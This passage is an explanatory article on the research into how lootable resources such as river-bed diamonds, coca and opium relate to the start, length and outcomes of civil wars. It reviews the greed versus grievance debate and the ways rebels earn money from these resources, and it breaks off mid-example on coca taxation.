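# Lootable natural resources and the duration and success of civil wars

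## Civil wars, rebel income and the question of winning

A lootable natural resource is a raw material that a small group with little capital can extract, carry and sell. River-bed diamonds, opium and coca are the usual examples. Rebel movements in Angola, Sierra Leone, Burma and Colombia relied heavily on these resources to pay for their wars, and the practice spread around the end of the Cold War, when some groups lost their foreign backers. In *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, Ross (2006) found that the sale of gems, timber or drugs helped fund seven of the 92 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1988, and eight of the 36 that began later.

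Much of the research on these wars is about whether resource wealth starts them, which is known as the greed versus grievance debate. A separate question is whether, once a war is under way, the money helps rebels win or mainly helps them keep fighting. The evidence on this looks contradictory. Money buys rifles and recruits, so rich rebel groups should be strong, and strong groups tend to fight shorter wars because governments concede more to opponents who can hurt them. Yet most studies find that wars last longer when rebels live off contraband. *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (Conrad, Greene and colleagues, 2019) proposes as an explanation that some kinds of resource income help a group evade the army but not defeat it.

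### What counts as a civil war, and when it stops

A civil war is organised fighting between a state and a non-state group that kills more than a minimum number of people, though researchers disagree about what that number should be. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) lists 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Each killed at least 1,000 people in all, at least 100 a year on average, and at least 100 on each side. The last condition excludes massacres in which the victims had no organised defence.

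The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project whose figures many studies use, instead classifies conflicts by calendar year. It records an armed conflict when fighting between a government and an organised opponent causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year, and calls the conflict a war if deaths reach 1,000 that year. An insurgency that killed 40 people a year for twenty years would be a twenty-year conflict in the UCDP data but would not appear on Fearon's list. Pettersson (2026) notes in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* that thirty deaths between June and September make a conflict year, but thirty between November and February may be split so that neither year reaches 25.

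Onset means the start of a war, and even that can be hard to date. The first battle deaths in Eritrea's fight against Ethiopia came in September 1961, but the conflict did not reach 25 deaths in a year until three years later.

Duration is the time from onset to end, and the rules for the end differ more than those for the start. Fearon ends a war at a military victory, a wholesale demobilisation, or a truce or agreement followed by two years of peace. In the Uppsala data, an episode of conflict ends once a calendar year passes with fewer than 25 deaths, and any later fighting opens a new episode. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, prefer to ask whether an armed challenger still disputes the government's position as the final authority in the country. These rules can give very different end dates for the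 same conflict, as in Colombia, where rebels drew on the cocaine trade.

| Rule | Colombia's war or wars | Longest single war |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25 battle deaths a year (Uppsala) | 1964–2013 | 50 calendar years |
| At least 1,000 battle deaths a year (Uppsala) | 1985; 1992; 1994; 1996; 1999–2002; 2004–2005 | 4 calendar years |
| Fearon's list | One war, still under way when the data end | 37 years so far |
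| Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl | 1948–1966; 1978–2015 | About 37 years |

One of the best-known drug-funded wars thus counts as either one of the longest on record or a series of short ones, so findings about duration are only as reliable as the end dates they use. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl re-ran several published studies of civil war with their own list of wars, the results often weakened or reversed.

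### What makes a resource lootable

Snyder (2004), in *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?*, defines lootable wealth as high-value goods with low economic barriers to entry. Anyone with a pick, a shovel and a sieve can mine river-bed diamonds, and a smuggler can swallow the stones in an emergency. Diamonds from deep shafts are not lootable, because extracting them takes a large firm or a government.

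Resources also differ in geography. Point resources, such as oilfields and deep mines, sit at a few sites that soldiers can guard. Diffuse resources, such as river-bed diamonds and coca fields, lie across a wide area. Contraband means goods that rebels sell illegally, either because the law bans them, as with cocaine, or because the sale evades the state, as with much timber and many gems.

Rebels can also earn money from resources they cannot loot. The ELN, a Colombian guerrilla army, collected millions of dollars a year from oil companies in return for leaving them alone. Lootable wealth also does not always go to rebels. Siaka Stevens governed Sierra Leone for 17 years, until 1985, in an economy that depended on the same diamonds that rebels fought over in the 1990s. Snyder attributes the difference to whether rulers can secure a share of the trade.

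### How researchers measure the length of a war

Average length is an unreliable measure of how long civil wars last when some have not ended. In a hypothetical set of ten wars, seven ended after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 10 years, and three are still going after 12, 18 and 22 years. A researcher who keeps only the finished wars gets an average of four years. Counting the other three at their length so far raises the average to eight, which is still too low because those wars will last longer. If those three are the wars with diamond money, dropping them removes the cases the researcher wants to study.

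Statisticians call this problem censoring: the final length of a war still under way is unknown, though it must exceed the length so far. Duration analysis deals with it by asking a narrower question of each year. Of the wars still going at the start of the year, how many ended during it? That fraction estimates the hazard of termination, the chance that a war still going on ends in the next period. The survival curve plots the share of wars still going after each length of time. For the ten invented wars, the years in which something ended look like this:

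| Year of war | Still going at the start | Ended that year | Hazard | Share still going afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 2/9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1/7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 2/6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.3 |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by one minus the year's hazard, for example 0.9 × (1 − 2/9) = 0.7. The three unfinished wars are counted in the second column as wars that could have ended and did not, which keeps the curve at 0.3 instead of letting it drop to zero. A war that was only four years old when the data ended would be counted for those four years and then dropped, without being counted as an ending. The curve passes one half in year five, so the median war lasts five years, compared with three among the seven finished wars alone.

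The real data follow the same pattern. Of Fearon's 128 wars, 25 were still going when the data ended, including the six longest. The recorded lengths have a median of 5.5 years and a mean of 8.8. To account for the unfinished wars, Fearon fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve that lets the hazard rise, fall or stay level as a war ages. This raised the estimates to 7.1 and 11.1 years. The correction matters most for resource-funded wars, because ten of the 17 in which rebels relied heavily on contraband were unfinished, compared with 15 of the other 111.

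In a sample that mixes different types of civil war, the hazard (the chance that a war still being fought will end) can fall over time even if no single war becomes harder to end. Short-lived types, such as wars that grow out of coups, tend to leave the sample early, and the longer-lasting ones remain. Fearon found that the chance of an ending shrank slightly with each passing year across all 128 wars, but grew slightly after he allowed for different types of war.

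### Why a link between loot and long wars has several readings

If the survival curve for contraband-funded wars falls more slowly than the curve for other wars, the money may be prolonging the fighting. But long wars may also lead rebels to rely on contraband, or something else may cause both. Economists call this problem endogeneity.

Ross explains how, at the country level, resource dependence and war could be correlated even if dependence does not cause war. Many studies measure resource wealth as resource exports divided by national income. War drives out factories, while mines and oil wells cannot move, so a country at war becomes more dependent on resources even if they did not cause the war. Weak rule of law could also produce the correlation by deterring manufacturers and separately making rebellion more likely.

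Long wars may lead rebels to take up smuggling, which complicates the claim that smuggling prolongs wars. Insurgents in Colombia and Peru began to profit from the drug trade in the mid-1980s. Conflict in Colombia first appears in the Uppsala data some two decades earlier, so drug money cannot explain why that war lasted through its first twenty years. Rebels in Angola and Cambodia turned to gems around 1990 to replace lost foreign funding. Fearon suggests in a footnote that rebellion and trafficking may suit each other so well that any rebel group that survives long enough ends up trafficking.

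This would make contraband wars look longer even if the money had no effect. A group that the army destroys in its second year has no time to take up trafficking, so its war counts as one without contraband. If a group takes up trafficking in its twentieth year, its whole war counts as a contraband war, including the first nineteen years. Comparing the hazard of the war ending before and after the income began removes part of the problem, but it doesn't rule out common causes such as remote terrain, which can shelter both guerrillas and coca fields.

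Another approach is to use facts that a war can hardly alter, such as where a country's oilfields are and when they were discovered. This reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of war for a cause, but, as Conrad and colleagues object, the presence of a deposit does not show that rebels earn anything from it. Ross found that contraband was the only resource measure with a robust link to duration, but considered it unclear whether the money made wars last longer.

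### How civil wars end

Even a firm causal result about duration would not show whether resource money helps rebels succeed, because rebels can win or lose both short and long wars. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys, whose work Ross reviews, found that diamond wealth tends to shorten wars by helping one side or the other win militarily, but this finding alone does not show which side benefits.

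A war's outcome is the way it ends. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) distinguishes six outcomes. Two are government victory and rebel victory, in which the loser capitulates or the winner ousts or crushes it. A peace agreement settles or regulates all or a central part of the dispute, while a ceasefire only stops the fighting. "Low activity" means that fighting continues but causes fewer than 25 deaths a year. In the sixth outcome, one party ceases to exist in its old form, for example because several rebel groups merge.

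Low activity is hard to classify as success or failure. The Algerian rebel group GIA left the Uppsala data this way in 2003 but carried out occasional attacks for two more years. By 2010 its remaining members had joined another group that was still fighting. Other groups drop below the activity threshold because the army has nearly beaten them, they are exploring talks, or they are fighting one another.

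In *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, a briefing paper from the German development research institute IDOS (2015), Joakim Kreutz counted how 357 episodes of civil conflict ended between 1946 and 2012. The most common ending, at about 41%, was for the fighting to peter out with no clear outcome. Another 35% ended in victory for one side, 13% in a ceasefire and 12% in a peace agreement. Victories typically came after about six months of fighting and peace agreements after almost five years. Only nine victories came after five years or more.

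Those figures do not establish that a rebel group loses its chance of winning by fighting on for years. Wars that involve coups or collapsing regimes end in quick victories and leave the sample early, and the long wars that remain are mostly ones that neither side could have won quickly. To learn whether resource money makes rebel victory less likely, a researcher has to estimate the chance of each type of ending separately and compare groups that faced similar armies.

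The coding of end dates can also leave rebel victories out of the data. Many datasets treat Afghanistan since 1978 as one continuous war. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl split it into four, with new wars starting in 1992, 1996 and 2001, each time after rebels had taken power and faced new opponents. Up to 2016, the first coding gives a single war of nearly forty years with no winner, while the second gives three rebel victories.

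## Greed versus grievance: whether resource wealth starts civil wars

The best-known statistical claim about resources and civil war is that such wars are more likely to start in countries whose economies depend on raw materials. Two Oxford economists, Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, posted it on a World Bank website in the spring of 2000. By June the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* had reported it, and the last quoted Collier's remark that "diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend".

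Most political scientists at the time explained rebellion by motive. In their view, people take up arms when repression, exclusion or inequality becomes bad enough, and rebellions are rare because grievances that severe are rare. A few economists had instead modelled rebellion as an industry that profits from looting. They assumed that greed is common everywhere, so wars should break out wherever the opportunity for profit is unusually good. The debate between these two explanations became known as greed versus grievance.

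### Collier and Hoeffler's model

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, tested the two accounts against each other. Their data cover 161 countries from 1960 to 1999 and contain 79 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 combat deaths a year and at least 5% of the deaths on each side. They asked whether a war began in each country in each five-year period. They left out periods in which an old war continued, to keep the start of wars separate from their length.

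They measured resource wealth as primary commodity exports (crops, fuels, metals and other raw materials) divided by GDP. Their method was a logit regression, which adds up weighted country characteristics to estimate the log odds of war, meaning the logarithm of the chance that a war starts divided by the chance that none does. In their main version the commodity part looks like this:

log[p / (1 − p)] = c + 18.9s − 29.4s²

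Here p is the chance that a war starts within five years, and s is exports as a fraction of GDP. The term c combines everything else in the model: schooling, economic growth, years since the last war, the size and spread of the population, and its ethnic and religious make-up. For a country that is average in all those respects, c is about −4.3. As exports rise, the s term raises the risk and the s² term lowers it. The s² term has little effect at first, because the square of a small fraction is tiny, but its effect grows faster. The risk therefore peaks at s = 18.9 / (2 × 29.4), or about a third of GDP.

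| Commodity exports as a share of GDP | Commodity terms | Log odds | Risk of a new war in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.30 | 1% |
| 16% (sample average) | +2.26 | −2.04 | 11.5% |
| 32% (peak) | +3.05 | −1.26 | 22% |
| 50% | +2.11 | −2.19 | 10% |

The risk of civil war first rises with a country's commodity wealth, then falls. Collier and Hoeffler argue that commodities give rebels something to extort, but a government with enough commodity wealth, such as Saudi Arabia's, can pay for an army that makes rebellion hopeless.

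The curve is not visible in the raw averages. Commodity exports averaged 15% of GDP in the periods when a war began and 17% in the peaceful ones. But the peaceful cases tended to be well below or well above the average, while the war cases clustered around it. Because a few rich, peaceful exporters could in principle produce this pattern by themselves, Collier and Hoeffler dropped the four with the highest shares (Saudi Arabia, Guyana, Oman, and Trinidad and Tobago) and still found the curve.

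The grievance measures did much worse. Income inequality, land inequality, religious diversity and ethnic polarisation did not predict war, and political repression did so only when the economic variables were left out. Removing the grievance variables from a model containing both sets reduced its accuracy by an amount that chance alone would produce about one time in six. Removing the opportunity variables reduced it by far more than chance could explain. The final version kept one grievance measure. The risk of war nearly doubled where the largest ethnic group made up between 45% and 90% of the population.

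### From greed to opportunity to feasibility

In a 1998 paper, Collier and Hoeffler assumed that rebels fight at a loss and recover their costs after winning. By 2004 they had dropped this assumption as untenable, because rebel groups often more than cover their costs during the war. They also conceded that their data could not reveal motives. Looters and idealists with an exaggerated sense of injustice both need money, recruits and somewhere to hide, so a statistical test of where wars begin cannot tell them apart. Collier and Hoeffler claimed to have shown that opportunity matters, and wrote that their evidence did not imply that rebels are necessarily criminals.

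Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, went further with the feasibility hypothesis, which holds that a rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily possible. The motive hardly matters, in this view, because some leader with some cause will take the opportunity. They support the hypothesis by comparing budgets. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200–350 million a year, equal to 20–34% of the output of the region they controlled. Britain's Conservative Party, then in opposition, spent about $50 million, or some 0.002% of British output. Most groups that hate their government cannot come close to affording an army. Feasibility need not depend on natural resources, however, since the Tigers raised money from Tamils in North America.

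The resource effect shrank when Collier and colleagues re-estimated it with five more years of data, better figures throughout, and 71 war starts in the main model instead of 46. The predicted risk of war was now 2.2% for a country with no commodity exports and 5.0% at the new peak, where those exports equalled 25% of GDP. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and it lost even that significance in several of the paper's own checks, including one that used the Uppsala list of wars. When they filled in missing figures statistically to include all 84 wars, the main commodity coefficient fell from 7.0 to 1.7. They suspected that the data were at fault, because the added wars included those in Afghanistan and Cambodia, where official export figures omit the drugs, gems and timber that helped pay for the fighting.

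The 2009 case for feasibility rests more on three other variables: mountainous terrain, the share of young men in the population, and France's military protection of governments in its former African colonies until 1999. Collier and colleagues illustrate their combined effect with two hypothetical territories of 50 million people. One is a single country with French protection, few young men, no mountains and no commodity exports, and they put its risk of war over five years at 0.3%. The other consists of five countries of 10 million, each with many young men, terrain like Nepal's, no protection, and commodity exports at 25% of GDP. They put the chance of a war somewhere in that territory at 99.8%.

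That last figure appears to be an error. The paper puts the risk in each small country at 28.5%. If the five risks are independent, the chance that all five stay at peace is 0.715 to the fifth power, or 19%, so the chance of at least one war is 81%. Using 0.285 instead of 0.715 reproduces the published number. The gap between the territories is still very large, but high commodity exports explain little of the risk in the more dangerous one. A country with the same terrain, young men and lack of protection, but average exports and an average population, has a risk of 32.9%. Raising its exports and shrinking its population to 10 million lowers the risk, because the smaller population reduces it more than the higher exports increase it.

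### Fearon's re-analysis

By then, Fearon (2005) had already challenged the original result in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*. He reproduced Collier and Hoeffler's finding with their data, then changed one thing at a time.

He first examined the wars missing from the regression, which could use a case only if every variable had a value. Of the 79 war starts, 27 lacked at least one. The missing value was usually economic growth over the previous five years, which is unsurprising because countries approaching war tend to stop producing good statistics. The result therefore left out about a third of the wars, and there was no reason to think that they resembled the rest.

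Fearon then replaced the five-year periods with single years. The choice of periods was arbitrary, and yearly figures existed for most of the variables. Commodity export figures were available only every fifth year, so he interpolated the years between. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because three-quarters of the variation in export shares is between countries rather than over time. The yearly format required fewer consecutive years of economic data, which allowed him to recover sixteen of the lost war starts.

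The next step was to remove control variables that showed little or no relation to war in the yearly data. If the commodity effect is robust, removing them should change it little. The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a commodity effect at least this strong if there were none.

| Version of the model | Cases | War starts | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods, original controls | 750 | 52 | below 0.001 |
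| Single years, same controls | 4,466 | 69 | 0.08 |
| Also without ethnic and religious diversity | 4,515 | 70 | 0.15 |
| Also without ethnic dominance | 4,605 | 70 | 0.21 |
| Also without population spread | 5,008 | 73 | 0.19 |

Income, growth, population size and years of peace remained strong predictors in every row, but commodity exports did not. Fearon also went back to the five-year periods and estimated the missing values statistically, which brought the number of war starts to 75. In the original model, the risk of war rises from 1.1% for a country at the 10th percentile of export share to 11% for one at the 90th. With the missing cases restored, it rises from 2.3% to 7.4%.

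The evidence for the inverted U was also weak. When Fearon let the data determine the shape of the curve, risk rose until exports reached 20–25% of GDP and then levelled off, with too few cases above 50% to draw conclusions about that range. Collier and colleagues disputed this in 2009 and reported that the inverted U fitted their larger dataset better than Fearon's logarithmic curve.

Fearon showed that a headline result had depended on how the years were grouped into periods and on which wars had complete data. This does not mean that commodity exports have no effect. The estimates stay positive, and a rise from 2.3% to 7.4% would matter a great deal if it were real. Yearly data are also not obviously better for studying a process that may build up slowly, as the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte have pointed out.

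His other objection is a stronger challenge to the link with rebel finance. The data behind the most famous claim about diamonds and war included neither diamonds nor drugs. They came from a World Bank export measure that covers food, drink and tobacco, crude materials such as rubber and wood, fuels, vegetable and animal oils, and metals such as copper and tin. Diamonds and other gems belong to a different trade category, and customs offices do not record cocaine.

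The commodity-export measure mostly reflects oil and cash crops, and large profits from those depend on controlling a national system of production or distribution, which rebels almost never do. Rebels can extort money from farmers and oil firms, but governments can tax the same exports more easily, so it is not clear why rebels should benefit more. Fearon nonetheless wrote that, other things equal, better funding opportunities for rebels probably do raise the risk of civil war. He objected to using commodity exports to measure those opportunities.

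### Oil, weak states and war as a cause of dependence

Oil exporters might have more civil wars even if rebels cannot easily loot oil. Earlier work by Fearon and his fellow political scientist David Laitin had found that countries earning more than a third of their export revenue from fuels faced about twice the yearly risk of civil war as others at the same income. Fearon's explanation is that a state living on oil revenue has little need to build a tax service that reaches every district, so its administration is thinner than those of equally rich states and less able to stop a small rebellion from growing. Oil also makes the state, or an oil-producing region, a more valuable prize.

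To test the first part, Fearon used surveys in which investors rated how reliably governments in 115 countries honoured contracts. Oil exporters scored worse than other countries at the same level of income. Exporters of other commodities also scored somewhat lower, but most of that difference disappeared once he accounted for fuel exports. How a government treats foreign investors is only an indirect guide to whether its police can find guerrillas.

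Macartan Humphreys's *Natural Resources, Conflict, and Conflict Resolution* (2005) separates some of the mechanisms that could link oil to war by comparing past production with remaining reserves. If rebels fight for wealth they hope to capture, the risk of war should depend on the oil still in the ground. If oil instead weakens the state or breeds resentment over who gained and who lost from it, the risk should depend on how much a country has already pumped. Humphreys found that the onset of war was more closely related to past production, which is evidence against the hope of future booty as a motive. Fearon reports that Humphreys also found a strong relationship between diamond production and the risk of war, but argued that the data did not support easier rebel finance as the reason.

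The comparison cannot distinguish the weak-state explanation from the grievance explanation, since both predict an effect of past production. It is also weaker evidence against the explanation that rebels fund themselves from current output, because a country that produced a lot of oil last year usually produces a lot this year and already has pipelines and foreign staff that rebels can threaten.

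All these studies treat the resource figures as given and test whether they predict war. Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2009), in *Natural Resources and Violent Conflict*, asked whether war affects the figures themselves. War can raise the export share of resources by driving out other industries. Measuring exports before the war begins only partly solves this problem, because years of low-level violence may already have driven those industries out.

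They therefore separated dependence, the usual export share, from abundance, the estimated value per person of the land, forests, fuels and minerals a country possesses. They then used a method called instrumental variables, which works in two stages:

1. Predict each country's dependence and income from factors that should not themselves cause war, such as latitude, distance from the coast, openness to trade, presidential government and the value of its resources.
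2. Use those predicted values, in place of the actual ones, to explain where wars begin.

The second stage removes any influence of war on a country's exports, provided that the first-stage factors affect war only through dependence and income. In this stage, the effect of dependence disappeared and the effect of income was almost three times as large as before. The first stage also showed that countries with longer records of peace were less dependent on resources, as one would expect if conflict causes dependence. Abundance went with a slightly lower risk of war, because countries with more resources tended to be richer. A substantial increase in resource wealth (one standard deviation) cut the risk from 7.1% to 6.9%.

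These results depend on the assumption about the first-stage factors, which is open to doubt. A presidential system might well affect the risk of rebellion directly, for instance by leaving the losers of an election with nothing. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte replaced their abundance measure with data on mineral reserves or on oil, statistical checks rejected some of the factors, but the main results held without them. Some key results became statistically insignificant in a stricter version of the model that compares each country only with itself over time. The study also applies estimates of resource wealth from 1994 and 2000 to earlier decades, and it does not measure what rebels can steal. It gives good reason to doubt that the export share causes war, but weaker support for the idea that resources keep the peace.

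### The case for grievance

Laurie Nathan (2005), a South African specialist in peacemaking, attacked Collier and Hoeffler's whole project in *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, complaining that they had tried to explain civil wars and rebels' motives without studying either the wars or the rebels. Extortion is central to their explanation of the commodity result, but their data contain nothing on it. They inferred it from a correlation and supported it with a single book on resource wars, whose author, according to Nathan, put grievance among the chief causes. Even proof that rebels extort would not show that they rebel in order to extort, since rebels with a just cause also need money.

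The criticism of the grievance measures matters more for the debate, because Collier and Hoeffler's argument needs those measures to fail for the right reason. Nathan gives several reasons why they might fail even if grievance causes wars:

- Repression gives people a reason to rebel and also makes rebelling more dangerous. If the two effects are of similar size, a regression will find nothing, though both are real.
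- National averages can hide local injustice. A country's income inequality may be unremarkable while one region is destitute. About 40% of the armed conflicts between 1946 and 2001 affected less than a tenth of the country's territory.
- The measures of ethnic and religious tension record how many groups a country has and how large they are. They contain no information on whether one group mistreats another.

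Collier and Hoeffler read low income, slow growth and poor schooling as signs that recruits are cheap, but these conditions could equally be signs that people are angry. They reply that if poverty caused war through resentment, inequality should also make war more likely, and it does not. This is a fair point, but it relies on national inequality figures whose relevance is disputed.

Nathan's argument shows that the 2004 study could not dismiss grievance, but it does not show that grievance causes wars. Testing that required measuring exclusion group by group, as Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min did in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010). They used a dataset covering politically relevant ethnic groups around the world since 1946, which records whether each group had a share in executive power. Groups shut out of power were more likely to be involved in rebellion, especially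 if they had recently lost power. Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug later found that economic gaps between groups also raise the risk, although inequality between individuals had shown no such effect.

A group's exclusion may be partly a response to the threat it poses, since a ruler who expects a coup from one group has good reason to keep it out of the army and the cabinet. Still, grievance does predict civil war when it is measured better. The newer evidence does not refute the feasibility explanation, because many excluded groups never rebel, and the cost of raising an army is one plausible reason.

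### What survives about onset

Michael Ross reviewed fourteen statistical studies in 2004 and found few points of agreement. In Nathan's summary, there were four:

- Oil makes the onset of war more likely, above all wars of secession.
- Gems, drugs and other lootable goods do not make onset more likely, but they tend to lengthen wars.
- Legal farm products have no evident link to war.
- The link between onset and primary commodities as one broad category is not robust.

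The last point has held up best. William O'Brochta pooled 69 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Natural Resources and Conflict* (2019) and found no overall relationship between natural resources and conflict. That average may well conceal effects that cancel out. Päivi Lujala and colleagues, for example, found in 2005 that lootable diamonds and diamonds from underground mines had opposite effects on how often countries were at war. But the result does rule out treating "resources" as a single cause with a single effect.

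The finding that oil makes civil war more likely is more widely accepted but not secure. Collier and colleagues found in 2009 that including fuel exports did not improve their model, and Brunnschweiler and Bulte found no evidence that oil in particular raises the risk. Where studies do link oil to the start of war, the evidence supports weak states and resentment as explanations at least as much as rebel income.

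Lootable goods fit the rebel-finance explanation best, but the studies that made it famous did not measure them. Later studies that did measure diamonds have had mixed results. Lujala and colleagues found little sign that diamond deposits in general raise the risk of a civil war starting, though river-bed diamonds may raise the risk of ethnic wars. A weak effect would fit the histories of Colombia and Angola, where rebels turned to drugs or gems only after years of war. Ross examined wars in gem-producing countries case by case and found that in most of them, the gem trade also became important only long after the fighting started.

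Onset and duration therefore need separate tests. Some studies instead measure the incidence of war, meaning whether a country is at war in a given year, which depends on both how often wars start and how long they last. Suppose that peace lasts 50 years on average in two groups of countries, but wars last 5 years on average in the first group and 15 in the second, where rebels have diamonds. Countries in the first group would be at war 9% of the time (5 years in every 55), and those in the second 23% (15 years in every 65). A study of incidence would report that diamonds more than double the amount of war, even though they did not make wars more likely to start.

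Collier and Hoeffler's 1998 paper assumed that whatever prolongs wars also starts them. In 2004 they withdrew the assumption, calling initiation and duration "radically different processes". Even a careful study cannot separate the two completely. A rebellion enters their list only once it has killed 1,000 people in a year, so a group that the army crushes after a few months never counts as an onset. If diamond or drug money helps a small insurgency survive long enough to reach that threshold, the war will appear to have started because of resources, even though the money only kept an existing insurgency going.

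## How rebels earn money from diamonds, drugs, timber and oil

To earn money from a natural resource, a rebel group needs control of a production site or a transport route. Workers have to extract or harvest the commodity, carriers have to get it to market, and a buyer has to pay for it. The group then has to spend the proceeds on weapons, food and wages. For most commodities, some of these steps are easy and others are hard, which largely determines how rebels profit from them.

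Rebels can most easily control a point resource, such as a mine. But Conrad and colleagues point out that the army also knows where the mine is and usually has heavier weapons.

Extraction is easy when unskilled people can do it with hand tools, because the rebels then need only labour, which they can hire, coerce or tax. When extraction requires engineers, pumps and spare parts, the rebels depend on a company that can leave.

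How easily a good can be transported depends mostly on its value per kilogram. In 1988, Sierra Leone's illicit diamond syndicates exported an estimated $250 million worth of stones, according to Snyder. The table shows roughly how much $250 million worth of various goods would weigh, using round prices within their 1990s range.

| Commodity | Assumed price | Weight of $250 million worth |
|---|---|---|
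| Rough diamonds | $200 a carat | 250 kg |
| Gold | $10,000 a kg | 25 tonnes |
| Cocaine, bought in Colombia | $2,000 a kg | 125 tonnes |
| Hardwood logs | $250 a cubic metre | about 800,000 tonnes |
| Crude oil | $20 a barrel | about 1.7 million tonnes |

One pickup truck could carry the diamonds, while the logs would fill about 30,000 lorries and the oil about six of the largest tankers. Light, valuable goods other than minerals and drugs may also fund rebels. Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates the resource trade, mentions reports that Nepal's Maoist insurgents earned much of their income from a rare fungus prized in Asia as an aphrodisiac.

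How easily rebels can sell a commodity depends on whether it is legal and who is buying. Buyers of a commodity that is illegal everywhere, such as cocaine, are already criminals and have little reason to avoid rebels. Legal goods have a far larger market, but rebels need at least one buyer who doesn't ask or doesn't mind where the goods came from. Such buyers can be companies as well as shady middlemen. Inkstick Media's *Rebels with a Business Cause* describes research by the political scientist Rachel Sweet, who obtained 126 contracts between private companies and the Rally for Congolese Democracy, the largest rebel group in the Second Congo War.

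Rebels with money can still struggle to buy weapons if they are cut off from arms dealers. Smuggling helps, because a route that takes diamonds out can also bring ammunition in. The Taliban in Afghanistan could sometimes get weapons without buying them. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago reports that farmers paid their opium tax in cash, blocks of opium or other goods, including vehicles and weapons.

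### Four ways of earning

Rebels can run production themselves, with hired or forced labour, and sell the output. This direct extraction lets them keep the whole profit, but they have to guard, feed and supervise a workforce in a place the army can find.

Rebels who use extortion leave production to others and take a share from miners, planters or companies by threatening force. They do this repeatedly, which distinguishes extortion from one-off theft. The United Liberation Front of Assam, a separatist group in north-east India, extorted millions of dollars from tea plantation owners over decades. Payers sometimes get something in return. *Beyond Greed*, a review of why armed groups tax, describes a spectrum from plunder through protection rackets to something close to state taxation, in which the group recognises the payer's rights.

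Rebels who smuggle move goods secretly or protect those who do. They are useful to smuggling networks because they can use force to punish rival traffickers, fight off police and hold border crossings. They don't need to control the place where the goods originate. Conrad and colleagues cite Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, which earned money by smuggling diamonds out of Sierra Leone. Rebels in Burundi never gained control of their own country's coffee industry, but they earned significant income by smuggling coffee out of neighbouring Congo. Smugglers can often switch routes if the army closes one, so Conrad and colleagues expected smuggling to prolong wars more than extortion would.

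Rebels can pay for a war by selling booty futures, which are rights to resources they have not yet captured. Inkstick Media's *Rebel Reliance* reports on work by Bryce Reeder and colleagues, who argue that rebels often sell these rights when they cannot loot the resource, as with an oil refinery. Laurent Kabila's movement in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) sold booty futures in 1996–97.

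The price of a booty future depends on the war. Suppose a mining concession would be worth $100 million to a company, the rebels have a 20% chance of capturing it, and there is a 50% chance that they would then keep their promise. The most the company should pay is

$100 million × 0.2 × 0.5 = $10 million.

If the chance of capture rises to 60%, the right is worth $30 million. Rebels can therefore raise the most this way when they are already doing well. A link between booty futures and rebel victory would also be hard to interpret, because investors prefer groups that look likely to win.

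### Diamonds from rivers and diamonds from pipes

Diamonds form deep underground, and eruptions carry them up in pipes of volcanic rock. Stones still in the pipe are called primary diamonds. Erosion washes others out, and rivers scatter these secondary diamonds through gravel, often far from the pipe.

Secondary diamonds are the lootable kind, and they are easy to sell because a dealer can mix them with legal stones. Controlling them is harder because a deposit scattered along many kilometres of river is difficult for anyone to monopolise. A group that holds the area may do better by letting others dig and taking a share. At a primary deposit, a government can tax the mining company and station troops at the gate. Rebels may extort money from the company, but they would struggle to run the mine.

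If rebel finance matters, the two types of diamond should have different effects on war. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore (2005) tested this in *A Diamond Curse?* with a new database of diamond deposits and production worldwide. In a simple comparison, civil wars broke out more often in countries with diamonds, especially secondary ones. With controls for the usual predictors of war, secondary diamonds still raised the risk that an ethnic war would start, but not the risk of other wars. Secondary diamonds were also associated with a higher incidence of civil war, especially in ethnically divided countries. Primary diamonds reduced both the onset and the incidence of ethnic war. The effects of diamonds were much stronger after the Cold War.

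Later work supports the result for secondary diamonds better than the one for primary diamonds. In *Diamonds, Rebels and Farmers*, Rigterink (2020) used geology, which war cannot change, to predict where diamonds should occur. She found that secondary diamonds affected conflict but found no effect for primary ones. Ross combined the Lujala classification with estimates of the value of production, rather than recording only whether a country produced diamonds, and found that primary diamonds made war more likely to start. It is therefore doubtful that deep mines reduce the risk of war.

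The finding on secondary diamonds may reflect the jobs that diamonds provide as well as the money they bring rebels. Digging for them in river beds employs many unskilled people, so it affects both what a potential recruit could earn without fighting and what a commander could steal.

### Coca and opium

Farmers grow coca on small plots and process the leaves into a crude paste with cheap chemicals. Buyers take the paste to laboratories that turn it into cocaine, which traffickers move abroad. The FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla army, could make money at each of these stages without growing coca itself. It charged growers and the buyers who came to them a levy that Colombians call *gramaje*, from the word for gram, and it also took part in trafficking. *Funding rebellion* (Walsh, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) lists the group under both extortion and smuggling of coca.

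The choice of stage matters because the price rises from one stage to the next. The example below uses invented prices and a 10% levy, the rate the Taliban typically charged opium farmers. The group taxes enough coca to make 125 tonnes of cocaine a year.

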